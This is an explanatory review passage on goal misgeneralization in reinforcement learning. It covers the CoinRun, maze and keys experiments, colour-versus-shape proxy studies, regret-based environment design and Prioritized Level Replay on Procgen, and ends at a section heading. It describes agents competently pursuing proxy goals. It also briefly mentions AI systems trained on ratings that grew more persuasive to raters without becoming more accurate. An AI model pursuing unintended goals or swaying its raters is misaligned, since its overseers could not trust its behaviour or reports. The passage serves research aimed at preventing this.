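# Choosing training levels to prevent goal misgeneralization: environment design, Procgen and mazes

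## Levels, proxy goals and the choice of training levels

Goal misgeneralization occurs when a trained AI system stays competent in new situations but acts as if it were pursuing a goal other than the one its designers intended. A common example is a simulated mouse that learns to run through mazes to a piece of cheese. If the cheese was in the same corner of every training maze, the mouse may later run to that corner when the cheese is somewhere else. Unsupervised environment design (UED) is a family of training methods in which an algorithm keeps choosing or generating an agent's training situations based on how the agent is performing. Researchers developed UED to make agents learn faster and cope better with unfamiliar situations, and only later asked whether it also affects which goal an agent learns.

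### A mouse in a maze

Both subjects belong to reinforcement learning, in which a program called the agent learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. The agent's policy is the rule that assigns a probability to each possible action based on what the agent observes. In the experiments relevant here, the policy is a neural network. Training runs the agent many times and adjusts the network so that actions that led to more reward become more probable.

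In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) built a maze task, Cheese in the Corner, that is simple enough to work through by hand. A mouse moves on a 13-by-13 grid in which some squares are walls. At each step it tries to move up, down, left or right. The only reward is +1 for reaching the cheese. An episode, which is one run through one maze, ends when the mouse reaches the cheese or after 128 steps. The network receives the whole maze as input, with the walls, the mouse and the cheese on separate layers, so a failure to reach the cheese can't be explained by missing information about where it is.

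The return is the total reward of an episode, with later rewards counting for less. A reward that arrives after t earlier steps is multiplied by γ^t, where γ (gamma) is the discount factor, here 0.999. If the shortest path to the cheese takes d moves, the best possible return is γ^(d−1). This is 1 when the cheese is on the next square, about 0.98 when it is 20 moves away, and about 0.91 when it is 100 moves away. This mild discounting slightly favours short routes, but the return depends almost entirely on whether the mouse gets the cheese at all. Because a policy can involve chance, researchers usually work with the expected return, the average over many runs.

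### Why levels are the unit of training and testing

A mouse trained in only one maze could memorize a sequence of turns. To find out whether it has learned anything more general, we have to test it in other mazes, so it is natural to describe training and testing in terms of levels. A level is one concrete instance of an environment, such as a maze with fixed walls, start position and cheese position. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021) write in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that the need for generalization comes from training and testing on different collections of levels. "Zero-shot" means that the agent gets no further training on the test levels.

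In procedural generation, a program produces mazes from random numbers, so nobody has to draw thousands of them by hand. The generator for Cheese in the Corner, for instance, puts a wall on each free square with probability 25%. The best-known collection of procedurally generated environments is Procgen, a suite of 16 small video games that OpenAI released with *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019). A number called the seed determines each level. Researchers usually train an agent on 500 levels of a game (200 in the easy setting) and test it on the full range of levels.

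Cobbe and colleagues also measured how much variety an agent needs. They trained agents on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels and found strong overfitting to the small sets in almost every game. Agents needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap between training and test scores. In another experiment, they replaced random levels with one fixed sequence. The agents became competent at the first several levels, but a test on random sequences showed that they had learned almost nothing about the game in general. The thesis *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (2023) also uses Procgen, with the same training and test split.

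Training on many levels does not prevent goal misgeneralization if the intended goal and a proxy coincide in all of them. If ten thousand mazes have different walls but the cheese is always in the same corner, a mouse can learn a lot about walls without learning whether the cheese or the corner matters. Kirk and colleagues object to purely procedural benchmarks for a related reason. If everything varies at once, an experimenter cannot say precisely what an agent has or has not generalized to, so they recommend adding factors that the experimenter controls. The mazes in this literature include such factors. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) left the walls of Procgen's maze game random and controlled where the cheese was placed.

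### Proxy goals, and two failures that resemble goal misgeneralization

"Go to the corner" is a proxy goal here because it calls for nearly the same behaviour as the true goal, "go to the cheese", in most training levels but not in some new ones. Abdel Sadek and colleagues sort levels by whether they distinguish the two goals. When the cheese is in the corner, every best route to the corner is also a best route to the cheese, so training in that level gives the mouse no reason to prefer either goal. In a distinguishing level, a policy that is optimal for the proxy goal can score badly on the true goal. For example, if the cheese is elsewhere, a mouse can take the shortest path to the corner and sit there until the episode ends, though another corner-seeking mouse might run over the cheese on its way. The share of distinguishing levels in the underlying training distribution is called α.

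If α is zero, both goals earn the same return throughout training. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) explains that the goal the policy ends up following then depends on the inductive biases of the network and the learning algorithm, and on chance factors such as the network's random initial weights. The paper uses "goal" only to describe behaviour, so the network need not represent the goal or have anything like a desire for it.

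A mouse that misses the cheese in a new maze may have stopped doing anything competent, for instance by running into a wall until time is up. This is a capability failure rather than goal misgeneralization. Shah and colleagues show both kinds of failure in one agent, which had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert partner. When they flipped its visual input upside down, it got stuck in one place. When they swapped the expert for a partner that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent skilfully followed that partner around the obstacles and kept collecting penalties. Its competence made the second result worse than the first, because an agent that stands still in this task gets a reward near zero.

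Defining goal misgeneralization exactly is harder than recognizing clear cases. Langosco and colleagues say it occurs when the reward in the new situation is low and the agent's path is more probable under a model of a goal-seeker than under a model of a mechanical rule without a goal. In a small grid world, they could calculate the probability that a policy was a goal-seeker. It was 0.9999 for a policy that walked to the goal's old location and about 0.07 for one that had memorized a route and failed when its start position changed. They concede that the calculation quickly becomes infeasible in larger environments. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) notes that the definition also doesn't specify how low the reward must be. Shah and colleagues add the condition that the system must be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new situation; otherwise, they count the case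 as a capability failure.

A cruder test works well enough for the maze. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also score the trained mouse on a reward that they never use in training, +1 the first time it reaches the corner. If the mouse has a low cheese score and a high corner score, it can still navigate but uses that skill to reach the corner instead of the cheese. Low scores on both would suggest that it can no longer navigate.

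A misspecified reward can produce the same run to the corner. If the designer had rewarded the mouse for reaching the corner, it would run there, ignore the cheese and receive the full reward. Langosco and colleagues use the score to separate the two cases. Under a misspecified reward, the agent does something unintended that scores highly, while in goal misgeneralization the reward is correct and the agent scores poorly on it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) applies the distinction to AI systems more broadly. Its example of a misspecified goal is an experiment in which AI systems trained on people's ratings of their answers became more persuasive to the raters without getting more answers right. Its example of misgeneralization is a game-playing agent that ran to the place where a coin had always been in training.

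The fix for a bad reward is to rewrite it. The mouse's reward is already correct, so the fix is to change the experience the mouse learned from, which mostly means changing the levels.

### Ways of choosing levels

The simplest way to supply levels is domain randomization, which draws them from a fixed distribution regardless of the agent's performance. A curriculum changes the mix of levels as the agent learns. A separate neural network can choose the levels, but *Training Stability under Adaptive Curricula* (2026) also lists simpler mechanisms, including scoring levels, replaying old ones and evolutionary search. With any of these mechanisms, the distribution of levels shifts during training, partly because of the agent's own progress.

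Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) gave the adaptive approach its name and general form in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*. They observed that someone who wants to train a warehouse robot in simulation can easily say that objects may lie anywhere in a bin, but cannot list every awkward arrangement or say how often each should come up. In their approach, the developer supplies only an environment with free parameters, such as the positions of the obstacles in a maze, and an algorithm picks settings of those parameters to suit the current policy. Each setting is a level. *Beyond Fixed Tasks* (2025) describes the aim as an agent that generalizes across all possible settings. Later papers often describe the approach as a game between a student and a teacher, where the teacher picks the levels that are highest on some measure of usefulness. *Dreaming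 in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) notes that domain randomization is the special case in which every level counts as equally useful.

Everything turns on the measure. An obvious candidate is difficulty: pick the levels where the agent's return is lowest. Dennis and colleagues point out what goes wrong. The lowest return of all comes from a maze whose goal is walled off, and an algorithm that searches for low returns has every incentive to build such mazes, from which the agent learns nothing. Their alternative was regret, the gap between the best return achievable in a level and the return the agent gets there. Written out for one level θ (theta) and a policy π (pi), with V for expected return, it is

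$$G(\pi;\theta) \;=\; \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\theta) \;-\; V(\pi;\theta).$$

The first term is the expected return of the best policy for that level, and the second is what the actual policy gets.

Suppose a mouse has learned to navigate perfectly and always heads for the top left corner, and we put it in three mazes. In the first, the cheese is in that corner, 20 moves away. In the second, the cheese is also 20 moves away, but down a side passage that the mouse's route does not enter. In the third, walls seal off the cheese.

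| Maze | Best possible return | Return of the corner-seeking mouse | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0 |
| Cheese elsewhere, within reach | 0.98 | 0 | 0.98 |
| Cheese sealed off | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A skilled mouse that seeks the corner has zero regret in both the ordinary maze and the impossible one, but close to the maximum of 1 in the maze that separates cheese from corner. Regret doesn't show why a mouse fell short, and a beginner that bumps into walls has a regret of 0.98 even in the ordinary maze. Early in training, high regret therefore mostly reflects incompetence. As the mouse learns to navigate, this source of regret disappears, and a skilled corner-seeker still has high regret only in levels where the cheese lies elsewhere. An algorithm that prefers high-regret levels will select these without anyone having to guess in advance that the corner was the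 proxy goal.

Under domain randomization, the same levels contribute very little to the training objective. If one maze in a thousand has its cheese away from the corner, a mouse that fails in all of those mazes and runs perfectly in the rest loses about 0.001 of return on average. With a discount factor of 0.999, taking one extra step in every maze loses about the same amount. Real training always stops a little short of perfection, so it could easily leave either flaw in place.

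### The question

Goal misgeneralization can arise when levels that separate the goal from its proxy are rare in training. A curriculum determines which levels an agent sees, so a curriculum based on regret could plausibly prevent this problem. One can turn this idea into a training objective by seeking the policy with the smallest worst-case regret.

This approach works only if the algorithm can find distinguishing levels and the reward is correct in them, both of which Abdel Sadek and colleagues explicitly assume. The algorithm must also be able to recognize high regret. In a maze, a shortest-path calculation gives the best possible return, but in most complex environments nobody knows the best policy, so practical methods use an estimate of regret, which may be poor. There is also no settled theory for predicting, from an agent's training history, what it will pursue outside training.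 *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) aims to make progress on this problem.

The evidence consists of demonstrations of goal misgeneralization, benchmark experiments on curricula, later re-examinations of those experiments, proofs, one direct test with its control experiments, and work on other remedies. Benchmark experiments are the most common, but they mainly measure whether agents solve unfamiliar levels, and an agent can get better at that while still pursuing the wrong goal.

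## Demonstrations that capable agents pursue the wrong goal

Langosco and colleagues ran four experiments that they describe as the first demonstrations of goal misgeneralization in deep reinforcement learning. They modified three Procgen games so that the training levels left it unclear what earned the reward, then tested the agents in levels where the possible goals required different behavior.

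The agents saw only the game's pixels, and their networks had no memory of earlier frames. In the standard run, they trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm. Earlier Procgen agents had needed far fewer levels to generalize, so a shortage of levels can't explain why these agents pursued the wrong goal. Their behaviour was consistent across several random seeds.

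| Experiment | Training levels | Test levels | Apparent goal of the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | Coin at the right end | Coin in a random reachable place | Move right |
| Maze I | Cheese in the upper right corner | Cheese in a random place | Go to the upper right corner |
| Maze II | Yellow line in a random place | Yellow gem and red line in random places | Go to the yellow object |
| Keys and Chests | Twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests | Collect keys |

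### Running past the coin

In the platform game CoinRun, the agent starts at the left end of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. Reaching the coin earns 10 points and ends the episode, and nothing else earns points. During training, the coin was always at the right end next to a wall, and the agent learned to reach it reliably. In the test levels, the agent still handled the obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues distinguish this from a capability failure in the same game, which they caused by changing the contrast of the agent's input image.

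An agent that ignores the coin will still touch it fairly often, because many coins lie on the way to the end. The raw score can therefore be misleading. In *CoinRun* (2023), a separate replication with the same numbers of levels and training steps, the agent got the coin in 59.13% of test levels, while a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The agent's small advantage may only reflect greater skill at avoiding monsters, lava and places to get stuck.

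As a similar control, Langosco and colleagues estimated how often an agent would miss the coin if it were invisible. Their agent missed the visible coin less often, so it may not have ignored the coin completely. Other evidence suggests that such agents do ignore it completely. Shah and colleagues trained their own CoinRun agents and measured nearly identical rewards with visible and invisible coins. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024), Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues found signs that a CoinRun agent's internal state does not represent the coin at all.

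If the agent ignores the coin, it might simply be moving right, or it might be heading for the tall wall that had always been beside the coin. Langosco and colleagues tested this by making the end wall permeable. An agent that sought the wall should have stopped there or come back after passing through. The agent reached the wall in 114 episodes and kept moving right through it every time.

The same test revealed a difference between two parts of the agent. PPO trains an actor, which chooses the actions, and a critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come, on top of a shared network. The critic's estimates help determine which actions training reinforces. Across 950 images from different stages of levels, these estimates were much higher at the end of a level, and the presence of a coin made no significant difference. With the permeable wall, the critic's estimate peaked just before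 the agent passed through the wall, but the actor kept going. Apparently the critic had learned to assign a high value to the wall, while the actor had learned to move right. Langosco and colleagues warn that such differences could lead an agent to pursue the wrong goal even if its critic had learned the true value of every situation.

### Corners, keys and colours

Maze I tested an idea that Evan Hubinger had proposed on a forum in 2020. The original Procgen game puts the cheese in a random place, but the modified training levels always had it in the upper right corner. When the cheese was in random places again, the mouse ignored it and went to the corner. The mouse had learned to navigate unfamiliar mazes, but it used that ability to reach the corner instead of the cheese. A habit of moving up and right would not explain this behaviour, because the route to the corner usually includes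 detours in other directions.

In Keys and Chests, the proxy was collecting keys, a step toward the goal of opening chests. The agent moves through a maze, picks up keys and spends one key on each chest it opens. Only opening a chest earns reward. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. In levels with twice as many keys as chests, half the keys were useless, but the agent still went out of its way to collect all of them before opening the last chest, which could only lower its discounted return. Sometimes it tried to reach the pictures of keys in the inventory display at the top of the screen, and spent the rest of the episode on this while a chest stayed closed.

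Langosco and colleagues describe the agent's apparent goal as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. This description is less precise than "move right", and they did not test it against alternatives as they had with the wall in CoinRun. An agent that sought chests but had a fixed habit of gathering keys first would behave much the same for most of an episode, although that habit would not easily explain the attempts to grab keys from the inventory display. They say that showing a plausible proxy exists is enough for their purposes.

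Maze II removed the location cue by putting the goal, a yellow diagonal line, in a random place in each training maze. The test mazes contained a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, so the agent could match either the colour or the shape of its old goal. It went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials, which don't include cases where it had to cross the red line to get there. Whether this is a mistake depends on what the designer wanted. If the designer wanted it to look for lines, the agent learned a different goal even though the reward was correct in every training level.

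### Testing for a goal

To apply their definition of goal misgeneralization, Langosco and colleagues need a way to tell a goal-seeker, or "agent", from a mechanical rule without a goal, or "device". They borrowed a framework that compares the probability of a path τ (tau) under each. Nobody knows in advance which reward function R the agent would be maximizing or which rule d the device would be following, so each probability is an average over all the candidates:

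$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)=\sum_{R} p(\tau\mid R)\,\eta_{\text{agt}}(R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)=\sum_{d} p(\tau\mid d)\,\eta_{\text{dev}}(d).$$

The weights η (eta) express how plausible each candidate is before anyone has seen the path.

They calculated both quantities in a grid of 20 by 20 squares. The candidate goals, weighted equally, were all the accessible squares plus the square that actually held the goal. The candidate rules prescribed a move for each type of square that might lie ahead, such as a wall or an empty square. Both models allowed some random moves. The first two number columns below give negative logarithms, so a smaller number means a more probable path.

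| Path | −log p, agent | −log p, device | Probability of an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes to the goal at its training location | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goes to the old location after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Knows one route and is lost elsewhere | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Goes to the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

For the path to the goal's old location, the two logarithms differ by 15.9, which makes the path about eight million times as probable under the agent model as under the device model. Paths to the true goal are also more probable under the agent model, so this comparison shows only that the behavior is directed at some goal. Low reward, the other half of the definition, is needed to show that the goal is the wrong one.

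The researchers constructed these paths themselves rather than taking them from a trained network. A misgeneralizing path was the shortest route to the goal's old location, and a capability failure was a random walk of up to 50 steps that followed the memorized route if it crossed it. The calculation therefore shows that the definition sorts clear-cut cases correctly, but the evidence that the CoinRun agent or the mouse has a goal is still its behavior. The formulas also take a lot of computation in larger environments. The researchers point out that it is hard to choose sensible weights for the possible goals and that systems made up of several agents don't fit naturally into either category.

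### Why an agent learns one proxy rather than another

When several goals fit the training levels equally well, inductive biases help decide which one an agent learns. These are built-in tendencies of the network and the training algorithm to reach some solutions more readily than others. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn proxies that are easier than the intended goal, either because they involve simpler features or because they provide more frequent feedback. Keys, for example, provide more frequent feedback, since an agent can make progress on collecting them more often than it can open a chest. This expectation is reasonable but too general to predict what a particular agent will do.

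In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) found that low image resolution explains part of the Maze II result, which appears to show that colour is easier to learn than shape. The game shrinks its picture from 512 by 512 pixels to 64 by 64 before the agent sees it, which leaves only two or three pixels for the side of a square in the largest mazes. In a sample of 100 levels, the line disappeared completely in about half and the gem in about a fifth. The agent can't choose a red line that it can't see, so the 89% is fairly weak evidence of a preference for colour.

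They then built a simpler version of the task, with 5-by-5 mazes, no dead ends and objects in pure colours. A training run took 40 minutes on a GPU instead of 40 hours, so they could train more than 1,000 agents. In the first experiment, they trained 100 agents, differing only in random seed, to reach a yellow line, then tested each on the same 1,000 new levels. A competent agent reached an object in about 4 steps, compared with 96 for one that moved at random. Most of the agents stayed competent and strongly preferred the yellow gem to the red line, as in the original experiment, although several showed no preference.

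When the researchers replaced the red line with a green one, many agents chose the line over the gem, while others still chose the gem. They propose that this happens because the network receives the image as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. Yellow is a mixture of red and green, so an agent can learn to find a yellow line in either the red grid or the green grid. An agent that relies on the green grid will readily spot a green line, while one that relies on the red grid will spot the yellow gem instead. Training rewards both solutions equally, so the random seed can determine which one an agent learns.

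Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 more agents on black backgrounds and gave them a choice between a red and a green line. The agents split roughly evenly, and this choice of colour channel accounted for 56% of the variation in how strongly they preferred the yellow gem to the red line. Another 100 agents learned to reach a red line that was visible in only one channel. When these agents had to choose between a yellow line and a red gem, about half went for each. The researchers had expected no such split between colour and shape, since the agents had only one channel to learn from, and say they cannot explain it. Of 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one remained highly capable while strongly preferring a white gem to a yellow line. Because results vary this much between seeds, the behaviour of one trained agent is a poor guide to what its training levels teach.

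*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, from May 2026, looks for regularities across many training histories. The agents learned to reach an object in 8-by-8 mazes. The object had one of three colours and one of four shapes, and one agent trained on each of the 12 combinations. Copies of each agent then trained on a second goal, chosen from the eight red or black objects, which produced 96 more agents. The researchers tested all 108 agents on each of the 276 possible pairs from a set of 24 objects, with 100 episodes per pair. The set included a colour and two shapes that no agent had trained on. A larger set of 298 agents also included some trained with an irrelevant second object in the maze.

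The agents' choices were fairly orderly, although nothing in training had required them to have consistent preferences between unfamiliar objects. For each agent, the researchers gave every object a score, similar to a chess rating, and fitted the scores to three quarters of the object pairs. Excluding near-ties, the scores correctly predicted the agent's more frequent choice in 89.73% of the remaining pairs.

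On average, shape influenced these agents more than colour, the reverse of what Maze II seemed to show. The objects were larger and clearer than in Maze II, which may explain part of the difference, but shapes were also visible in the simplified mazes of Ramanauskas and Şimşek. The particular colour and shape also mattered. An agent trained on a red cross mostly pursued crosses, while an agent trained on a red diamond mostly pursued red things. Black, which was also the colour of the maze walls, had the weakest influence of all. A general ranking of colour and shape would therefore not reliably predict the proxy in a new task.

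Agents also kept preferences from earlier training. Those that learned to reach a blue diamond and then a red cross still favoured blue objects and diamonds afterwards. When the two goals shared a feature, learning the first could stop the agent from learning about the second. When an agent was trained on a red diamond and then a red cross, its preference for red grew, but it valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross.

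The paper offers a simple mathematical model of this effect. It describes an object by a list of features φ (phi), with one entry for each colour and shape, and assigns it the value v = φ · Sw. Here w is a list of ten numbers that training changes, and the matrix S expresses how readily the network picks up each feature and how much learning about one spills over to others. The higher the value, the more likely the agent is to pursue the object. If an agent trains to convergence on a goal with features φ, and no other object is present, the model changes w to

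$$w_{\text{new}} = w_{\text{old}} + \frac{1/\tau - v_{\text{old}}}{\lVert S^{T}\varphi\rVert^{2}}\; S^{T}\varphi ,$$

where v_old is the goal's value before this training and τ is now a constant that sets how high the value needs to rise. If the agent already values red, a red cross starts out with a high value, the numerator is small, and the agent learns little about crosses. In other words, a proxy that already works well enough leaves little pressure to learn anything better.

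Overall, though, the order of training had only a modest effect. On the full data, the model predicted the preferred object in 87.71% of clear cases. A variant that ignored the order of the two stages got 87.10%, and one that ignored the first stage got 77.28%. The study trained only one seed for each history, so its averages over many agents are more reliable than its results for individual agents, especially given how much the seed mattered in the colour experiments. We also can't apply the result directly to a curriculum over levels, because such a curriculum keeps the reward the same, while the two stages in this study had different goal objects.

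### How the training levels have to differ

Langosco and colleagues also trained a series of CoinRun agents, varying the share of training levels in which the coin was placed randomly. They measured capability failures by how often each agent died or got stuck in ordinary levels, and goal misgeneralization by how often it missed the coin and went on to the end in the test levels. Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced goal misgeneralization, and larger shares reduced it further.

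With 100,000 training levels, 2% is about 2,000 levels. In the replication described above, the baseline agent touched more than half of the randomly placed coins, so at a similar rate, an agent that ignored the coin would have missed the reward in only about 1% of all levels. α was therefore probably closer to 1% than to 2%. This is encouraging for ordinary domain randomization, because the informative levels did not have to be singled out or shown more often during training. It also suggests that methods for choosing levels are most useful when such levels are rarer than this or missing altogether.

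In Maze I, the researchers placed the cheese at random within a square region in the upper right corner and varied the region's width from 1 to 16 squares. As the region grew, the mouse did better in mazes where the cheese could be anywhere. But it kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large, which the researchers found somewhat surprising. With a region four squares wide, the cheese is away from the exact corner in 15 of every 16 levels, a far larger share than the 2% that helped so much in CoinRun.

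The likely reason is that these levels rule out one proxy but leave a similar one intact. A mouse that always goes to the upper right part of the maze and only then looks for cheese will get full or nearly full reward in every training level with a small region. It fails only when the cheese is far from that corner, which never happens in training. So α depends on the proxy, and can be close to 1 for "go to the corner square" but zero for "go to the corner area". A few levels with the cheese far from the corner might teach the mouse more than thousands with the cheese near it, though the experiment did not compare the two directly.

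In CoinRun, however, slightly varying the coin's position during training was enough to prevent the failure. Shah and colleagues replicated the experiment with a different training algorithm, a network with memory and a pool of about 100 million levels. They averaged their results over 10 seeds, with 1,000 test episodes for each. Agents trained with the coin always at the far right again ran past it when it was elsewhere. But when the coin's position varied over the rightmost 20% of the level during training, the agents learned to collect coins anywhere. The mouse, by contrast, apparently learned to look for cheese only near the corner. The two experiments used different games, algorithms and networks, so it is hard to say which of these explains the different outcomes. Together, the results give little support to any general rule about how much variation is enough.

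Training levels can also lack variety in something other than the positions of objects. In another experiment by Shah and colleagues, an agent on a small grid is rewarded for collecting apples while monsters chase it, and it can pick up shields that destroy them. In training episodes of 25 steps, monsters are almost always around and shields are useful. In test episodes of 200 steps, the agent destroys the monsters and then keeps collecting shields at the expense of apples. Its training rewards, which came from apples and never from shields, could have corrected this behavior, but always putting shields first worked well enough in short episodes. Training on episodes of 100 steps, which include periods without monsters, solved the problem.

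The researchers knew what to change in these experiments because they had kept it constant in training, for instance by putting the coin at the end of every level. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that they deliberately constructed many of their examples, which are therefore weak evidence of how often goal misgeneralization arises in ordinary training. They also describe the difficulty of anticipating all the relevant kinds of diversity as a core problem with adding diversity to training. Designers miss important kinds even in image classification. One system that assessed photographs of skin lesions was more likely to call a lesion malignant if the picture included a ruler, and its designers would have had to think of rulers to collect images that prevented this. A designer who can't identify the proxy in advance has to find the levels that expose it another way, for example by looking for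 levels where the agent does worse than it could.

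## Benchmark experiments on replaying levels: Prioritized Level Replay

Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel (2021) introduced *Prioritized Level Replay* (PLR), a curriculum that uses an agent's prediction errors to find levels it has not mastered. Uniform sampling gives every level the same chance throughout training, although a maze that teaches a beginner a lot may teach a skilled agent nothing. PLR instead scores each level the agent has played by these errors and replays high-scoring levels more often.

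The method only requires the environment to generate the same level whenever it receives the same seed, and doesn't build or alter levels itself. It also leaves the learning algorithm unchanged, so researchers can combine it with other ways of improving generalization.

### From prediction errors to the next level

At the start of each episode, PLR chooses between a new level and one the agent has already played. If the training set is finite, the probability of a replay equals the share of the set that the agent has played. For example, if the agent has played 50 of 200 training levels, the chance of a replay is 25%. Otherwise PLR picks one of the other 150 levels at random. Once the agent has played all 200, every episode is a replay.

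After the episode, PLR scores the level using the critic's value function V, which estimates the return still to come from a situation s. The temporal-difference error compares this estimate with the reward and the new estimate one step later:

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t),$$

where r_t is the reward at step t. The error is positive if the mouse comes upon cheese unexpectedly, and negative if the estimate falls without any reward arriving. For each step t of an episode with T steps, PLR adds up the errors from that step onward, giving later ones less weight. The level's score S is the average size of these sums:

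$$A_t=\delta_t+\gamma\lambda\,\delta_{t+1}+(\gamma\lambda)^2\,\delta_{t+2}+\cdots, \qquad S=\frac{|A_0|+|A_1|+\cdots+|A_{T-1}|}{T}.$$

The constant λ (lambda), here 0.95, controls how much later errors count toward earlier steps. If λ were 1, A_t would be the return the agent received from step t onward minus the return V predicted. The score is therefore roughly the average size of the prediction error over the episode. Because the formula takes absolute values, a surprising success raises the score as much as an equally surprising failure.

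PLR ranks the levels from the highest score to the lowest and converts the ranks into probabilities:

$$P_S(l_i)=\frac{(1/\text{rank}_i)^{1/\beta}}{\sum_j (1/\text{rank}_j)^{1/\beta}}.$$

The temperature β (beta) determines how strongly the weighting favours the top-ranked levels. On Procgen, Jiang and colleagues set β to 0.1, which raises 1/rank to the tenth power, so the second-ranked level gets about a thousandth of the top-ranked level's weight.

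A score goes out of date as the agent learns, because it reflects how the agent behaved when it last played the level. PLR therefore adds a staleness term, which favours levels that haven't come up for a while. If c is the number of the current episode and C_i is the episode in which level i last came up, then

$$P_C(l_i)=\frac{c-C_i}{\sum_j (c-C_j)}, \qquad P_{\text{replay}}=(1-\rho)\,P_S+\rho\,P_C .$$

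The staleness coefficient ρ (rho) was also 0.1 on Procgen.

Suppose there are four training mazes and the mouse has already played all of them. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that V predicted the same return throughout each episode and that γ and λ are both 1. The score is then the difference between the predicted and actual returns.

| Maze | Predicted return | Actual return | Score | Episodes since last played | P_S | P_C | Chance of being next |
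|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0 | 0.60 | 1 | 99.9% | 5% | 90.4% |
| B | 0.70 | 1 | 0.30 | 4 | 0.1% | 20% | 2.1% |
| C | 0.90 | 1 | 0.10 | 5 | under 0.01% | 25% | 2.5% |
| D | 0.02 | 0 | 0.02 | 10 | under 0.01% | 50% | 5.0% |

Maze A will almost certainly come next. Suppose the mouse finds the cheese there, and V had predicted a return of 0.8. A's new score is 0.2, which puts it behind B. B then has about a 92% chance of being chosen for the next episode, and A about 0.5%. The choice of β makes a big difference. With a temperature of 1, the original score-based probabilities would have been 48%, 24%, 16% and 12%.

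Maze D has the lowest score even though the mouse failed in it, because V correctly predicted the failure. Only the staleness term ensures that it still gets replayed. The term proved essential in practice. Sampling by scores alone did considerably worse than uniform sampling, as did sampling by staleness alone.

### The Procgen results

Jiang and colleagues tested PLR on all 16 Procgen games. In the easy setting, they trained agents with PPO on 200 levels of a game for 25 million steps, then measured the average return on 100 unseen levels. They repeated this with 10 random seeds per game. They compared PLR with uniform sampling, two data augmentation methods (mixreg and UCB-DrAC), and TSCL, an older curriculum that scores levels by how quickly the agent's returns are changing. UCB-DrAC, which augments the agent's images, had the best published result on the benchmark at the time.

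The table gives test returns relative to uniform sampling, averaged over the 16 games. In the hard setting, agents trained on 500 levels for 200 million steps, with five seeds per game.

| Method | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform sampling | 100% | 100% |
| TSCL | 103.0% | 103.9% |
| mixreg | 113.8% | 110.6% |
| UCB-DrAC | 129.8% | 126.6% |
| PLR | 128.3% | 135.0% |
| UCB-DrAC and PLR together | 176.4% | 182.9% |

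The main result was the combined method's 76% gain in the easy setting. PLR alone matched the previous best method in that setting and produced statistically significant gains in 10 of the 16 games.

These percentages average the ratio of each game's score to its baseline, so games with very low baselines affect the average most. The combined method raised the score from 1.7 to 10.3 in Dodgeball and from 3.7 to 14.3 in BigFish. These two games account for about two thirds of the 76% gain, and the average gain over the other 14 is about 30%. The researchers chose β, ρ and the scoring formula by comparing test returns on the same games, which could slightly inflate the results on the easy levels. But they reused these settings for the hard levels without further tuning, and PLR's advantage there was at least as large.

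PLR alone produced mostly small gains in the games most relevant to goal misgeneralization, each of which has a maximum score of 10. Cobbe and colleagues trained policies with blanked-out observations to find out what an agent can achieve without seeing anything.

| Game and setting | Blind policy | Uniform sampling | PLR | UCB-DrAC and PLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze, easy | 5 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 7.2 |
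| Maze, hard | 4 | 3.6 | 4.0 | 6.2 |
| Heist, easy | 3.5 | 2.8 | 2.9 | 4.9 |
| Heist, hard | 2 | 1.5 | 1.3 | 2.6 |
| CoinRun, easy | 5 | 8.6 | 8.8 | 9.0 |
| CoinRun, hard | 5 | 4.5 | 6.8 | 7.1 |

In Maze and Heist, where the agent must collect coloured keys and open locks to reach a gem, PLR alone did about as well as a blind policy or worse. The comparison is only approximate in the hard setting, because Jiang and colleagues used smaller training batches than Cobbe and colleagues. Still, a mouse that barely outperforms a blind one in new mazes isn't competent enough to be a clear case of goal misgeneralization. Langosco and colleagues trained their much more capable mouse on 100,000 mazes. CoinRun is the exception, since PLR made a substantial difference on its hard levels.

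These scores are now mainly of historical interest. They measure how much a curriculum improved a standard agent in 2021, under a limited training budget. Later work, such as *Improving Generalization on the ProcGen Benchmark with Simple Architectural Changes and Scale* (2024), has tried to improve Procgen results in other ways.

Jiang and colleagues also tried other scores, such as how uncertain the policy was about its next action. These improved results in some games but made no difference or worsened them in others. A simpler version of the prediction error, which looks only one step ahead, did better. Jiang's later thesis, *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds*, reports significant gains from it across the benchmark, though slightly smaller than those from the full formula.

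### Do the levels get harder?

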